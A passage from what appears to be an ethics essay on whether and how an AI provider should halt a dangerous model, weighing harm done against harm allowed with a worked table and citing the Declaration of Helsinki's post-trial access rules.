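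Carlsmith raises a related doubt from the victim's point of view. Suppose Wilfred is lying injured by the road, and Maria would die if she stopped to help him. It seems that she may drive past. Wilfred has no reason to prefer being left to die to being run over, so Carlsmith can't see why Maria should have to give up her life to avoid running him over but not to save him. Replying that Wilfred cares about being wronged assumes that killing him wrongs him more than letting him die, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith also imagines someone who wakes up in Hell because he set up an automatic payment to charity and then cancelled it, instead of never setting it up.

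His objection still allows practical reasons for giving harm done more weight, for example that people are fallible and need norms that others can check. Those reasons are quite strong for an AI company, which estimates B and H itself and usually profits by carrying on. Extra weight on the harm it may do helps to correct for the temptation to continue. But the same reasoning would favour less weight where the company profits from halting, as when it retires an old model to move customers to a more expensive one.

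### What the provider still owes

Even when a halt only allows harm rather than causing it, and the danger of continuing is a good reason to halt, the provider should stop in the way that leads to the least harm.

- It should give enough notice for people to recover other protection. Public notice can be a mistake if criminals are misusing an open-weight model, since they will download it before the page closes. The developer can warn hospitals privately instead.
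- It should end the aid gradually where it can, closing the most dangerous functions first and keeping the ones that lives depend on until last.
- It should hand over the task, with the records, test results and perhaps money that a successor needs. Handing over the dangerous model itself would only move the danger.

Giving notice or withdrawing gradually prolongs the danger. In the invented model, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 deaths from a halt would occur only because people had given up other protection, which they could recover with a month's notice. Those 300 deaths are harm done, so they count three times. Suppose too that the danger is spread evenly over the year, so a month's notice brings a twelfth of it. The table gives the weighted total for each option, and the lowest is best.

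| Option | 0.1% chance of disaster | 1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for the year | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Halt at once | 700 + 900 = 1,600 | 700 + 900 = 1,600 |
| Halt after a month's notice | 700 + 125 = 825 | 700 + 1,250 = 1,950 |

At the lower risk, stopping suddenly is slightly worse than continuing, and stopping with notice is much better than either. At the higher risk, the laboratory should stop at once, and it then owes the 300 people whatever emergency help it can arrange.

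Medical researchers have a more definite duty. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets out ethical principles for medical research involving people. Its 2024 text requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, for participants to keep receiving a treatment they still need afterwards if the trial finds it beneficial and "reasonably safe". The sponsors and researchers, a health system or a government may provide the treatment. The previous version did not include the safety condition. A research ethics committee must approve any exception, and researchers must tell participants about the arrangements when asking for their consent.

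The condition fits a model that turns out to harm the trial's own patients. Its implications are less clear if the model is safe for them but dangerous to other people, since a trial normally measures safety for its participants. A laboratory in that position should probably ask the committee for an exception. The exception would harm patients much less if the laboratory arranged before the trial for radiologists to take over the readings.
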